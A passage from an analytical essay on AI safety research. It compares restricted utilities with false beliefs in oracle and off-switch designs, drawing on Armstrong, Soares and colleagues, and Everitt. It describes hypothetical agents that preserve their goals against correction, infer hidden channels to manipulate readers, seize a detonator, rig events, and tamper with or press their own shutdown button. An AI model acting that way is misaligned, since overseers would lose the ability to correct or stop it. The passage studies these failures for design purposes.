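If the sensor's fee comes out of the same utility, both agents will pay up to 4, although the agent with doubled utility seems keener to learn. For that agent, the fee also counts double when the coin lands heads, so a fee of 4 costs it 1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × 4 = 6. The values and the costs have both grown by a factor of 1.5, which is the Ω of the original derivation.

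The two agents behave differently if the designers double only the prize and subtract the fee separately, as a penalty of the same size in every world. The agent with doubled utility will then pay up to 6 to consult the sensor, while the reweighted agent will still pay no more than 4.

With a restricted utility, this discrepancy becomes enormous and goes in the opposite direction. Suppose the chance of erasure is one in a billion and an hour of extra computing would raise the oracle's accuracy score by 1,000 points. An oracle that believed in the erasure would value the hour at 1,000 points, but the indifferent oracle values it at a millionth of a point, because the score counts only if the erasure happens. If the penalty for computing also applies only in the worlds of X, it shrinks by the same factor, and the indifferent oracle works exactly as hard as the believer. But if the designers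 subtract one point per hour of computing in every world, perhaps to save electricity, the believer still does the extra computing and the indifferent oracle computes as little as it can. The designers could even infer how unlikely the indifferent oracle thinks the erasure is from the size of the penalty at which it stops working.

That behavioural difference is real, but it arises because the change applies to only part of the utility. The proofs in the previous section assume that the designers scale everything the agent cares about. In practice, the designers would have to check that the restriction covers every penalty, including small ones that engineers add for convenience.

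Information about whether the message will be erased is worthless to both oracles. The one with a false belief thinks it already knows. The indifferent one would gain nothing from learning that its message will get through, and learning that the message will be erased would not change what it does.

### Whether an agent would change itself back

Armstrong worried about stability partly because of evidence and partly because of self-improvement. An AI that can rewrite its own program might find the designers' change and remove it. In the June 2015 discussion of oracles, one reader doubted that the method would work, because the AI could see how its designers had programmed it. The reader compared the method to putting an AI in a box and telling it there is no box. Another said that once a system can modify itself, "it was programmed to do that" is no longer a good explanation for why it would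 do anything.

Armstrong replied that the oracle makes decisions in the ordinary way and only its values are unusual. Self-improvement might remove an odd decision procedure, but an unusual value system has a "much higher chance of being preserved". On this view, an improving agent corrects its errors and keeps its values, so a designer who wants a change to last should make it in the agent's values.

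The reader was not persuaded, and expected any separation of belief from action to bring unpleasant failures and "general fragility". They thought even an AI that cared only about miracles would become catatonic. Armstrong's design doesn't separate belief from action, but the prediction of catatonia has some merit, because an oracle that otherwise cares only about a one-in-a-billion event will do almost nothing when its utility includes the flat penalty for computing.

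Relying on stable values is also in some tension with one reason for the precaution, which was that an oracle might alter itself and come to care about its influence on readers. If its utility can change that much, the restriction might not survive either.

The usual argument that values are stable comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. He argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be reached if the system's future self still pursues it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the argument using a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. By default, the machine will have a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, because a successor with another goal would make fewer paperclips.

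Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Each action in their model has one part that affects the world and another that selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. In one example of the danger, an agent playing chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. The agent will type the command if it scores the future by whatever utility function it will have at that time, but not if it uses its current function, because its successor would stop trying to win. They found that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees what a modification will do and judges the result by its current utility function.

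In the coin example, suppose somebody will offer a bet on toss 101 that wins 2 on heads and loses 3 on tails. Before the offer, the agent with doubled utility considers removing the doubling. If it keeps the doubling, it will accept the bet, which is worth 1/2 × 4 − 1/2 × 3 = 0.5 by its current utility. If it removes the doubling, it will refuse the bet and get 0. So it keeps the doubling, as Armstrong expected.

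But the reweighted agent can reason in the same way about its belief. If it keeps a credence of 2/3 in heads, it will accept the bet, which is worth 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = 1/3 by its current credences. If it "corrects" the credence to 1/2, it will refuse the bet and get 0. It expects to lose 1/3 by making the correction, so it keeps the false belief. The two losses, 0.5 and 1/3, differ by the same factor of 1.5 as before. The two agents rank all acts in the same order, including acts of self-modification.

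The theorem of Everitt and colleagues supports the same conclusion, although their model holds the agent's belief fixed and covers only changes to its policy and utility. In that model, a corrected belief would appear as a changed policy, and the agent evaluates policies by its present belief. An agent that meets the theorem's conditions will reject any correction that it expects to lower its utility. Goal preservation is therefore a good argument that the restricted utility will last, but it gives no reason to think that the matching false belief would not last.

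Discovering the change would not lead the agent to undo it by conditionalization alone. V_V's clever oracle guessed that its builders had planted a falsehood. Suppose the reweighted agent finds its designers' notes and reads that they doubled its probability for heads on toss 101. The notes are just as likely to exist if the toss lands heads as if it lands tails, so the agent believes them and stays at 2 to 1. A person would drop the belief because it came from somebody's meddling and had nothing to do with the coin.

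To give up the belief, the agent needs a further rule, for instance that its credence in the outcome of a coin toss should equal that outcome's known chance, or that it should discard a prior it cannot defend. Sensible people follow rules like these, and the builders of a capable AI system might well want it to do the same. A reasonable agent need not accept any corresponding rule for values, so an agent that learned where its doubled utility came from could keep it. This seems to be the best argument for Armstrong's asymmetry, but it depends on a view about how agents ought to revise their priors, and that view does not follow from the mathematics of expected utility.

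Values may be less secure than Omohundro's argument suggests. Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three assumptions behind the argument. The agent must predict the future with a model and evaluate it by its current utility function, it must foresee how a modification would change its later behaviour, and the reward must not favour modification. Some common learning methods violate these assumptions. Model-free agents violate the first because they learn from experience which actions bring reward, without predicting consequences. Q-learning violates the second because it estimates the value of each action as if the agent would always choose the best actions afterwards. A reward function that the system has learned may violate the third by favouring modification.

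Armstrong and O'Rourke found a weakness of this kind in another of their indifference methods. To move an agent smoothly from one reward to another, they add a correction that makes up for what the agent loses in the switch. Deleting the correction would not change the agent's expected reward, so the agent has no motive to keep it. They suggest changing the correction slightly so that deleting it would lower the agent's expected reward.

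A restricted utility gives the agent only a weak motive to keep it. If the oracle went back to caring about its readers, it would write worse answers in the worlds where nobody reads them, which it counts as a loss. But that loss is weighted by one in a billion, so any flat penalty for guarding its program would outweigh it. A modification that took effect only after somebody had read the answer would not lower its utility, so the oracle has no reason to resist it. An oracle certain of the erasure would also ignore this danger, because it thinks that nobody will read the answer.

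Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a more basic objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They accept that an agent is normally more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps that goal, but deny that rationality forbids giving it up. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal is not irrational at any moment. Before it abandons the goal, it has not yet failed to pursue it, and afterwards it no longer has the goal, so it is not required to take steps to achieve it.

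This matters less for a machine that works as Everitt and colleagues describe. Such a machine compares keeping its goal with dropping it while it still has the goal, and picks the option with more expected utility, whether or not rationality demands that comparison. But if Southan, Ward and Semler are right, designers cannot count on an agent to protect a restricted utility merely because it is rational. They would have to build the comparison in, and an agent built that way would protect a weight on its beliefs just as carefully.

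## When the agent cares only about nearly impossible worlds

The agents in the coin examples always had a good chance of being in a world they cared about, but Armstrong's oracle does not. It expects somebody to read its answer, and if it is still running when that happens, it sees something that is almost impossible in the worlds of X, where the erasure happened. As long as X keeps some probability, however small, the proof of effective disbelief still applies, so the oracle will act on the most likely explanation in those worlds, even if that explanation is very strange.

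### The signal that noise replaced with itself

Armstrong worked through such a case with two AIs. A signal travels along a wire through a noisy gas and nearly always arrives intact. Very rarely, the gas molecules happen to move in a way that replaces the signal with a random one. Armstrong calls such an improbable coincidence a *thermodynamic miracle*. A second AI at the far end of the wire switches on if it receives one particular code of 100 binary digits, called ON, and deletes itself if it receives anything else. The designers send ON. They have made the first AI's utility constant in every world where no miracle replaces the signal.

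If a miracle happens, the second AI receives 100 random digits. The chance that these spell out ON is 2^-100, or about 8 in 10^31, so the first AI plans as if the second will almost certainly delete itself. Suppose the chance of a miracle is one in a billion:

| What happens in the wire | What arrives | First AI's credence | Do its acts matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No miracle | ON | 0.999999999 | No |
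| Miracle | Some other code | 10^-9 | Yes |
| Miracle | ON | 8 × 10^-40 | Yes |

Then ON arrives, as the first AI expected, and this rules out the middle row. The first AI's actions now matter to it only in the last row, where noise replaced the signal with an identical one. The second AI is running in that world, so the first AI does what it would have done if it had its ordinary utility and had seen the second AI start. It acts as if the unlikely replacement had happened, even though the original signal got through.

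The AI keeps acting after ON arrives, because the arrival makes a miracle extremely unlikely but does not rule one out. If it did, the AI's acts could no longer do any good and it would stop, as one reader at first expected.

The first AI makes plans that it knows it will almost certainly reverse, because in nearly all the worlds where it will have to reverse them, there was no miracle and the plans make no difference to its utility. Suppose it can prepare either to work alone, which is worth 10 if the second AI is off and nothing if it is on, or to work with a partner, which is worth 10 if the second AI is on and nothing if it is off. Preparing to work alone adds 10^-8 to its expected utility, and preparing for a partner adds 8 × 10^-39. So it prepares to work alone, and abandons the preparation when the code arrives.

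Another reader suggested a way to avoid relying on the coincidence. The designers send a single digit, which noise will very rarely flip. The AI gets its ordinary utility if the digit arrives flipped. If the digit arrives intact, the AI also gets a correction, equal to the utility it would have expected after a flip minus the utility it expects given no flip. Before the digit arrives, the correction gives the intact case the same expected utility as the flipped case, so the AI prepares only for a flip. Afterwards the correction is fixed, and the AI pursues its ordinary utility in the world it is actually in. Armstrong agreed that this seems to work. The correction resembles the one Armstrong and O'Rourke use to move an agent from one reward to another.

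### An agent certain that nobody assassinated Kennedy

In Armstrong's other example, the agent starts with an outright false belief, a prior probability of zero that President Kennedy was assassinated. Conditionalization can't raise a probability of zero, so the agent has to find another explanation for any evidence of the assassination.

If the agent is in charge of security in Dallas, it sends the Secret Service home. After the shooting, it decides that the films are fake, the witnesses are deluded and the body belongs to a twin or an actor. It infers a vast conspiracy, and it treats the popular conspiracy theories about the killing as part of the cover-up, because they all include a killing. When its investigations find nothing, it stops expecting anyone to confess and starts expecting new evidence to point to an assassination, since conspirators who have forged everything so well will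 presumably keep doing so. Eventually it considers a miracle more likely than such a perfect conspiracy. It concludes that Lee Harvey Oswald fired and missed, and that the president's head exploded at the same moment from unrelated natural causes. If it looks for other miracles and finds none, it settles on a single miracle that nobody can detect. By then it predicts the future almost exactly as someone who accepts the standard history would.

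To see how this can happen, suppose the agent starts with the invented weights in the first column below. Suppose also that an ordinary conspiracy has a one in ten chance of surviving each investigation, while a flawless conspiracy or a miracle always survives.

| Explanation | At first | After 12 failed investigations | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conspiracy | 10^-6 | 10^-18 | 10^-21 |
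| Single miracle | 10^-18 | 10^-18 | 10^-18 |
| Flawless conspiracy | 10^-20 | 10^-20 | 10^-20 |

Only the ratios matter. After 15 failures, the miracle is 1,000 times more likely than an ordinary conspiracy and 100 times more likely than a flawless one. But investigation cannot distinguish the miracle from a flawless conspiracy, because both predict the same evidence. The agent ends up believing in the miracle only because it started out thinking a flawless conspiracy was even less likely. If those two priors were swapped, the agent would make much the same predictions about the evidence but would go on believing in a hidden group that can forge anything, which might well affect whom it trusts.

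Armstrong thought the agent's errors would be worst after a moderate amount of investigation. The example suggests that designers may not be able to control an agent permanently with one false fact, because the fact's effects on behaviour fade even while the agent's belief stays at zero.

Armstrong's post *The president didn't die* considers an AI that assumes the US president has died on a certain day, whatever it observes. If someone shows it evidence that the president is alive, and the laws of physics make that evidence impossible to fake, it concludes that the laws of physics are wrong. Such an agent may settle on one harmless miracle or adopt a new physics, depending on which explanation it finds less improbable.

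The post compares this AI with one proposed by Daniel Dewey, which updates its models of the world normally but changes the fact about the president inside every model before each prediction. Suppose the president's death would have led to a nuclear war that left Paris a crater, and both AIs are walking around an intact Paris. The disbelieving AI concludes that someone has hidden the crater from it. Dewey's AI acts as if it were in the crater and uses what it sees of the real city to infer what the crater contains. When it sees an army barracks, for example, it starts digging under imaginary rubble for the remains of the barracks.

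An agent with a restricted utility would act like the disbelieving AI, even though its beliefs are accurate. It knows the president is alive and Paris is standing, but it cares only about worlds in which the president died. The only such worlds that fit what it sees are those in which something has made Paris look intact, so it plans as if a crater were hidden there.

### V_V's hidden channel

V_V objected that the oracle would find an explanation of this sort, and that the explanation would be dangerous. If the oracle sees that its users know an answer that the noise erased, it can infer that they have another way of getting it, such as reading it before it enters the noisy channel. Or it might infer that they are consulting an exact copy of the oracle. The copy will give whatever answer the oracle gives, so the oracle would have a reason to choose its answer for the effect the copy's answer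 will have.

Suppose the answer is 100 bits long and the users do something that shows they have all of it. In the worlds where the erasure happened, there are two main explanations. The noise may have reproduced the answer by chance, which has a probability of about 8 in 10^31, or a second channel may have delivered it. If the oracle gave such a channel a prior probability of 10^-12 (one in a trillion), the second explanation is about 10^18 times as likely as the first. Even with a prior of 10^-25, it would be about 100,000 times as likely.

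| Probability of a second channel | Before the users react | After |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle's credence | 10^-12 | 10^-12 |
| Effective probability | 10^-12 | Almost 1 |

The oracle's credence does not change, because the answer probably got through the ordinary channel, which would explain the users' reaction. But the oracle doesn't care about worlds where it got through that way, so it now acts as if people read its answers by a route that the erasure does not block. This gives it back the reason to manipulate them that the design was supposed to remove.

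Noise reproduces a 40-bit message with a probability of about 9 in 10^13, roughly the second channel's prior, so coincidence is the better explanation for any shorter message. But in Armstrong's example with two AIs, the code has to be long, because the chance that noise reproduces it is also the effective probability, before the signal arrives, that the second AI will switch on. The longer the code, the more firmly the first AI acts as if the second will stay off, and the more it will favour outlandish explanations if ON arrives. If it gives a hidden backup wire a probability of one in a trillion, it will then act as if that wire exists, and the coincidence that Armstrong describes will hardly affect its choices.

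V_V also suspected that the designers would define the event too narrowly. The oracle may care about a world in which its message does not technically count as read but still influences people. One reader found a similar gap in the example with two AIs. The miracle might occur just after the code, replacing some zeros with zeros and leaving ON unchanged. If any miracle in the wire makes a world count, the AI can act for the sake of that world, where the second AI receives the code normally. Armstrong replied that the definition must specify where the miracle occurs.

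### The condition on past and future

The same numbers support Armstrong's reply that the oracle behaves as its designers want until it sees evidence of a reader. Suppose a manipulative answer would gain the oracle 1,000 points if a second channel exists and lose it one point of accuracy if not. Before the users react, the effective probability of the channel is still 10^-12, so manipulation has an expected gain of a billionth of a point and an expected loss of about one point. After they react, the expected gain is almost the full 1,000 points. The designers therefore have to reset the oracle or switch it off before the users react, and the counterfactual oracle already shuts down in time.

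This remedy suits a system that gives an answer and stops, but not one that moves around and observes the results. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) imagine two AIs, Alice and Bob, who each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each cares only about worlds in which the other is switched off, where the laser will miss and a correct coordinate changes very little. Each therefore has no reason to slip anything harmful into its answer, and together they hit the asteroid. But if they are robots that can see each other, each has to act as if the other were off while watching it move. Armstrong and Levinstein expect them to invent complicated explanations and their behaviour to become "undefined". Alice's behaviour is still mathematically determined as long as she gives some probability to Bob being off despite what she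 sees, but her designers have no way to foresee which explanation she will act on.

The calculation for the manipulative answer assumed that, before anyone reacts, a second channel is no more likely in the worlds of X than in other worlds. Armstrong's condition, that X should change the oracle's expectations about the future but hardly any about the past, is meant to guarantee this. Suppose the designers had instead made the oracle care only about worlds where nobody reads its answer, for whatever reason. If the noise has a one-in-a-billion chance of erasing the answer, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the users have died, then death is the more likely explanation by 1,000 to 1, and the oracle will answer every question as if a disaster had struck. If X is the event that the noise erases the answer, and the noise is independent of everything that came before, dead users and hidden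 channels are as rare in the worlds of X as in all the others.

Armstrong calls the random event a *scrambling point*, a place where the chain of cause and effect breaks. The Kennedy agent eventually finds one. It believes in a different past, but the miracle connects that past to the future everyone else expects. The oracle needs the opposite, a single past that can lead to two futures, and its designers have to build the scrambling point.

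The condition does not fully answer V_V, because it concerns what X alone implies about the past. Noise together with a reader who knows the message is overwhelming evidence of a second channel, even though noise alone is no evidence of one. A running oracle with a restricted utility has to act on both the noise and the reader's knowledge.

The change in expectations about the future can make an agent's forecasts inaccurate. In a small experiment in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) trained a neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, giving it feedback only when its forecast had been erased before anyone saw it. When people saw the forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. So if a company would have earned 6 and the network forecast 6, the company earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero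 when the forecast was erased but not when people saw it, because the network was predicting what profits would be if nobody saw its forecast.

The oracle also predicts what people do after an erasure. If they ask a second oracle the same question and read its answer, the first oracle will predict a world shaped by that answer, so Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking again. In a discussion under *Oracle paper*, a commenter suggested making the oracle assume that people will ignore all its future answers too. Armstrong objected that all its answers would then depend on a vastly less probable world, full of very frustrated users. With ten questions and a 1 in 100 chance of erasure for each, the probability of that world is 1 in 10^20.

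### When the probability is exactly zero

In all these cases, the worlds the agent cares about keep some probability. The standard definition of the probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B. If B has probability zero, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The Kennedy agent avoids the problem as long as conspiracies and miracles remain possible. If it had ruled those out too, the films and the body would have had probability zero, and conditionalization would not tell it what to believe after seeing them. Commenters on Armstrong's example pointed out that a person in this position could undo the reasoning that had ruled out the truth, but an agent that can only conditionalize could not.

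An agent with a restricted utility never has this problem with ordinary observations, because it gives ordinary worlds nearly all its credence. If an observation rules out X completely, the agent's beliefs are still accurate, but it assigns every act the same constant value. In that case the disbelieving agent still has preferences, but it has no credences to apply them to.

As long as X is possible, this accurate knowledge makes no difference to what the agent does, unless something is exempt from the restriction, like the flat penalty for computing. When X becomes impossible, expected utility permits any act, so the designers can add a rule for breaking ties. They could have the agent shut down or return to its ordinary utility. If it returned to its ordinary utility, its true beliefs would immediately guide it to act sensibly in the world it is in. The disbelieving agent has no credences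 with which to follow such a rule. This looks like the example that the critic under *Utility vs Probability* asked for, where indifference works but false belief fails.

But designers can repair the false belief too. Several theories allow conditional probabilities to be defined even when the evidence has probability zero. Karl Popper and others treated the probability of A given B as basic, so it can have a value even if B has probability zero. Another approach replaces zero with an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than any ordinary positive number, so that the division works. A third approach gives the agent a ranked list of probability assignments, and the agent turns to the next one when the first assigns its evidence probability zero. If the first assignment gives X probability one and the second contains the agent's true credences, the disbelieving agent will recover exactly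 when the indifferent one does. If both also use the second ranking to break ties, they will again make the same choices.

On a real machine, rounding may reduce the differences between acts to zero without anyone intending it. The constant can in theory have any value. Suppose it is 5, and the first AI has just seen ON arrive. The worlds it cares about now change an act's expected utility by something like 10^-38, but ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits, so every act scores exactly 5. The engineers could restore the AI's preferences by dropping the constant and rescaling the probabilities of the worlds it cares about so that they add up to 1, which is the same calculation the disbelieving agent does.

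## When the agent can influence the event

The proofs so far assume that the agent can form beliefs about X but cannot affect it. If the agent can change the probability of X, it has another way to raise its expected utility. A restricted utility and a false belief can then lead to different choices, even if the designers have rescaled everything the agent cares about.

Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if X happens, and its designers have fixed its utility at 0 if X does not happen. The probability of X is 0.01. The agent can do nothing, or pull a lever that raises the probability to 0.02 but reduces the agent's utility by 1 unit in the worlds where X happens.

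| | Pull the lever | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted utility, constant 0 | 0.02 × 9 = 0.18 | 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 | Pull |
| Certain of X | 9 | 10 | Do nothing |

An agent that is certain of X has no reason to use the lever, because it already assigns X a probability of 1. But the indifferent agent will give up a tenth of the value it can get in worlds where X is true to make those worlds twice as likely.

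Each value in the second row is the first-row value divided by the probability of X under that act: 0.18 / 0.02 = 9 for pulling the lever and 0.10 / 0.01 = 10 for doing nothing. We divide because an agent that becomes certain of X drops the other worlds and rescales the rest. When the agent could not affect X, every act had the same divisor, so the division did not change the ranking. Here the divisor for pulling the lever is twice the divisor for doing nothing, which reverses the ranking.

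Doubling the odds has the same problem in a milder form. For an act a, the divisor is 2P(X | a) + P(¬X | a), which is 1.02 for pulling the lever and 1.01 for doing nothing. An agent with doubled utility in X would pull the lever even if doing so lowered its utility in the worlds of X by up to 5 units, while an agent with doubled odds would accept a loss of up to about 4.95. The restricted agent would also accept a loss of up to 5, but the agent that is certain of X would accept none. The disagreement is therefore largest in the extreme case, which Armstrong's oracle relies on.

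A commenter on *JFK was not assassinated* considered an agent whose utility is constant in every world where somebody assassinated Kennedy. If the agent sees even a tiny chance of influencing whether the assassination happened, it may be extraordinarily keen to do so. Suppose that, after a thorough investigation, it puts the chance that Kennedy secretly survived at 10^-18. Changing the past would require very strange physics, but if the agent thinks a research programme has a 10^-15 chance of managing it, that is 1,000 times the chance that Kennedy survived anyway. The agent will therefore pursue the programme to try to make its own world one in which Kennedy lived. An agent with a prior of zero for the assassination has no reason to do this, since it already thinks Kennedy survived.

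### Where to put the zero

The Kennedy agent's zeal depends on the constant being low. If the designers had set it higher than any utility the agent could achieve in a world where Kennedy lived, the agent would want to make sure that he had died.

The earlier derivation could ignore the zero point of utility, because adding 100 to every world left the gaps between acts unchanged. It matters once the agent can affect X. Suppose an agent values X and ¬X equally, so that it has no reason to influence which one happens. Its designers can write this preference with any number they like, and then double the utility in X:

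| Utility in X and in ¬X | After doubling in X | What the agent now wants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 20 and 10 | To bring X about |
| 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Nothing in particular |
| −10 and −10 | −20 and −10 | To prevent X |

All three rows start from the same preferences and end with different ones.

In the lever example, raising the constant from 0 to 10 makes the agent indifferent to whether X happens. Pulling the lever is then worth 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 10 = 9.98 and doing nothing is worth 10, so the agent doesn't pull it, just as an agent certain of X wouldn't. Any constant above 8 is enough to stop it pulling this lever. But with a constant of 9, it would still pull a lever that reduced its utility by only 0.1, and with a constant of 11, it would give up some utility to make X less likely.

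So the constant has to equal what the agent can expect in the worlds of X. The example sets this at 10, but for a real agent it is an expected utility, an average over many worlds weighted by the agent's own probabilities. *Utility vs Probability* concludes that designers cannot choose the constant from outside, as they can when doubling a utility. They need access to the agent's probabilities. That removes much of the practical advantage of changing the reward, which was that nobody had to touch the agent's model of the world.

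A single constant can also fail when different acts need different constants. Suppose the constant is still 10, but the agent can no longer do nothing. Act A yields 9 in the worlds of X and leaves the probability of X at 0.01. Act B yields only 8 there but lowers the probability to 0.004. An agent certain of X chooses A. The indifferent agent expects 9.99 from A and 9.992 from B, so it chooses B, which makes the worlds where it does badly less likely. To match the agent certain of X, the designers would need a constant of 9 for A and 8 for B.

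### A correction for every history

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already proposed a correction that varies with circumstances. In Armstrong's example, a person sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint that it is turning against humanity. An AI that expects this will take control of the detonator, the explosives or the person before it does anything suspicious. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as carrying on, it would probably leave the explosives alone, because a plan that ignores them is simpler.

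Making the two equal on average once is not enough, because they can become unequal later. *Utility vs Probability* gives the example of a coin flip that someone the agent dislikes is betting on. Suppose the agent loses 10 units if this person wins the bet and nothing otherwise. Before the person picks a side, heads and tails are each worth −5 on average, so the agent doesn't mind how the coin lands. Once the person bets on heads, heads is worth −10 and tails 0, so the agent has a reason to tamper with the coin.

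Armstrong's report therefore sorts worlds into groups that share the same history up to the moment of X. Within each group, it subtracts the average utility of the worlds where X happens from each of those worlds, and adds the average utility of the worlds where X does not happen. If X is the coin landing heads, the corrections are:

| | Tails | Heads, uncorrected | Correction | Heads, corrected |
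|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person bets on heads | 0 | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Person bets on tails | −10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The agent now has nothing to gain from tampering, whichever side the person picks. Armstrong proved that an agent with this corrected utility makes the same decisions before X whatever the probability of X.

But the agent still cares about the bet, and it acts just as if the coin could not land heads. However the coin lands, the agent gets 0 if the person bets on heads and −10 if the person bets on tails. It would therefore pay up to 10 units to talk the person into betting on heads, even though the coin is fair and either bet is equally likely to win.

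Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, explains that the belief the AI seems to hold depends on the direction of the correction. If the designers adjust the worlds of X to match those of ¬X, the AI acts as though X could never happen. If they adjust the worlds of ¬X instead, it acts as though X were certain. The paper also argues against simply making an AI believe that nobody will ever press its off button, both because false beliefs are dangerous and because "nobody will press the button" is hard to define in basic terms. Instead, the button sends its signal along a wire where a random event will almost certainly let it through but may block it. The designers need to define only this event and make the AI indifferent to it.

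The same paper extends the method to an agent whose designers will later replace its values. When they switch it from a utility u to a utility v, a correction takes away what it expects to gain under v and gives it what it would have expected under u if the switch had failed. The agent then neither resists nor seeks the switch, but it plans oddly. Suppose it can gain 5 units of u today or 8 next week, and its designers will change its values tomorrow. It plans as if they never will, so it waits for the 8, and by next week it no longer wants them. It will also sacrifice any amount of what it will value later for a tiny gain by its present values. Armstrong calls this a feature of the design, since indifference requires it, but concedes it may be undesirable.

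Someone also has to sort the worlds into groups. According to the 2010 report, people are unlikely to manage this and the AI would do it much better, but leaving it to the AI could be dangerous.

### Replacing a riggable event

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event *riggable* if it is not unriggable. In their concert venue example, the robot can rig whether a customer has a wristband, and it profits at the bar from doing so. It cannot rig the random age checks.

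One of their remedies replaces the riggable event with a similar, unriggable one. The designers choose a default policy, such as asking every customer for identification, and reward the robot according to whether the customer *would* have a wristband if the robot had followed that policy. This depends only on the customer's age, which the robot cannot change. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. Always asking for identification would be a terrible policy, earning −1 per customer on average, but the robot only has to calculate what would happen under it.

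Alternatively, the designers can leave the robot able to rig the event but remove its incentive to do so. Once the robot has finished at the door, they correct its reward by subtracting whatever it now expects to earn at the bar. A wristband is worth 1 at the bar and brings a correction of −1, so the robot gains nothing from handing out extra ones.

The counterfactual method is no use for an off switch. People who press the switch want the machine to stop because they pressed it, not because they would have pressed it under some other policy.

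### Indifference to an off switch

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and colleagues (2015) tried to work out the details of such a switch. An AI system is *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent's normal utility applies in worlds where they don't press the button, and its shutdown utility, which rewards it for stopping, applies in worlds where they do.

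The zero point causes trouble here too. If shutting down is worth too little, the agent will pay to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth too much, it will pay to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm the programmers. Soares and colleagues proved both results and then added a compensating term to the shutdown utility. For each first act a, the term is:

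f(a) = E[normal utility | button not pressed, a] − E[shutdown utility | button pressed, a]

Here E stands for expected value. The term makes the agent's expected utility after a press equal to its expected utility without one, so the value of act a is its expected normal utility given that nobody presses the button. They proved that the agent will not give up anything, however small, to change the probability of a press, and that it chooses its first act exactly like an ordinary agent that believes nobody will press the button.

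In the lever example, if the agent ignores the worlds outside X, this method gives pulling the lever a value of 9 and doing nothing a value of 10, the same values as for the agent that is certain of X. So a compensating term that depends on the act restores the equivalence that is lost with a fixed constant. This term builds the division by P(X | a) into the utility, which requires the agent's probabilities.

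With the equivalence restored, the agent again has the disadvantages of a false belief. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that gets a utility of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can watch the coin, or it can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Watching has an expected utility of 5. If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so expected utility given no press is 10. The compensating term then gives the agent 10 after tails as well, so it builds the arm. If an existing arm would press the button on heads, the agent has a reason to remove it. The same reasoning would lead an agent to take wild gambles and arrange for its button to be pressed in all but the best outcomes.

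An agent that falsely believed nobody and nothing would press the button might not behave like this. It could expect the button to stay unpressed despite the arm either because the coin is sure to land heads or because the arm will jam. If it thinks the arm will jam, it sees no point in building one. The compensating term reproduces only the belief about the coin, because it conditions on the button staying unpressed, which counts as evidence about everything that could cause a press. "Acting as if X were certain" therefore no longer has the one clear meaning it had when the agent could not influence X, since it could now describe several false beliefs that lead to different acts.

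Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online survey of such proposals, describes the same oddity in a simpler design. This AI assigns fixed weights of 75% to its normal utility and 25% to its shutdown utility, whatever the real chance that the button will be pressed. In the survey's example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The AI commits itself to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits, and then evaluates its plans as if the chance of impact had fallen to 25%. It could also buy a lottery ticket and commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket loses, which would seem to give the ticket a 75% chance of winning. The survey calls the button an "outcome pump".

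Armstrong's wire escapes the trap with the arm. In the formula that *Indifference utility functions* gives, the compensation comes from worlds where the button is down but the random event blocks the signal, and not from worlds where the button stays up. With the arm in place, the button goes down only on tails, and the agent's normal utility after tails is 0 even if the wire blocks the signal. So its compensation is worth 0 too:

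| Source of the compensation | Watch the coin | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds where the button stays up | 5 | 10 |
| Worlds where the button is down but the signal fails | 5 | 5 |

This works only if the agent cannot influence the random event in the wire. Even then, Soares and colleagues point out, the agent acts as if it had incorrect beliefs and will take bad gambles. Suppose somebody offers it a bet that applies only if the button is pressed. The agent wins 1 unit if the wire blocks the signal and loses 1,000 if the signal gets through. The signal almost always gets through, but when it does, the compensating term cancels the loss and adds the 1 unit that the agent would have won if the wire had blocked the signal. The agent therefore treats the bet as a sure gain of 1 unit and accepts it. Because the bet pays nothing unless the button is pressed, the agent even has a reason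 to press its own button, although it is indifferent to a press when no bet is attached.

Indifference also does not make the agent look after its off switch. Armstrong wrote in 2015 that the AI may dismantle the button if it needs raw materials. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent would not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines stop when somebody presses the button. Machines that fail to stop lower its shutdown utility, but the compensating term rises by the same amount.

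The survey describes a repair for the outcome pump, proposed by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, that replaces ordinary conditioning with the *do* operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Conditioning on an unpressed button makes the agent infer that whatever would have pressed it did not happen. With the *do* operator, the agent reasons as if somebody had set the button by hand, which cuts the button's links to its causes. The agent then infers nothing about the coin from the arm, so building the arm is worth 5 again. According to a comment under *A shutdown problem proposal*, which also uses the *do* operator, the agent acts as though no mechanism could cause a press. In effect, this is the belief that the arm will jam. The survey suggests that such an agent might still misbehave, because it ignores real correlations between the button and the rest of the world and may therefore give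 the actual world little or no probability.

### Agents with no preference about shutdown

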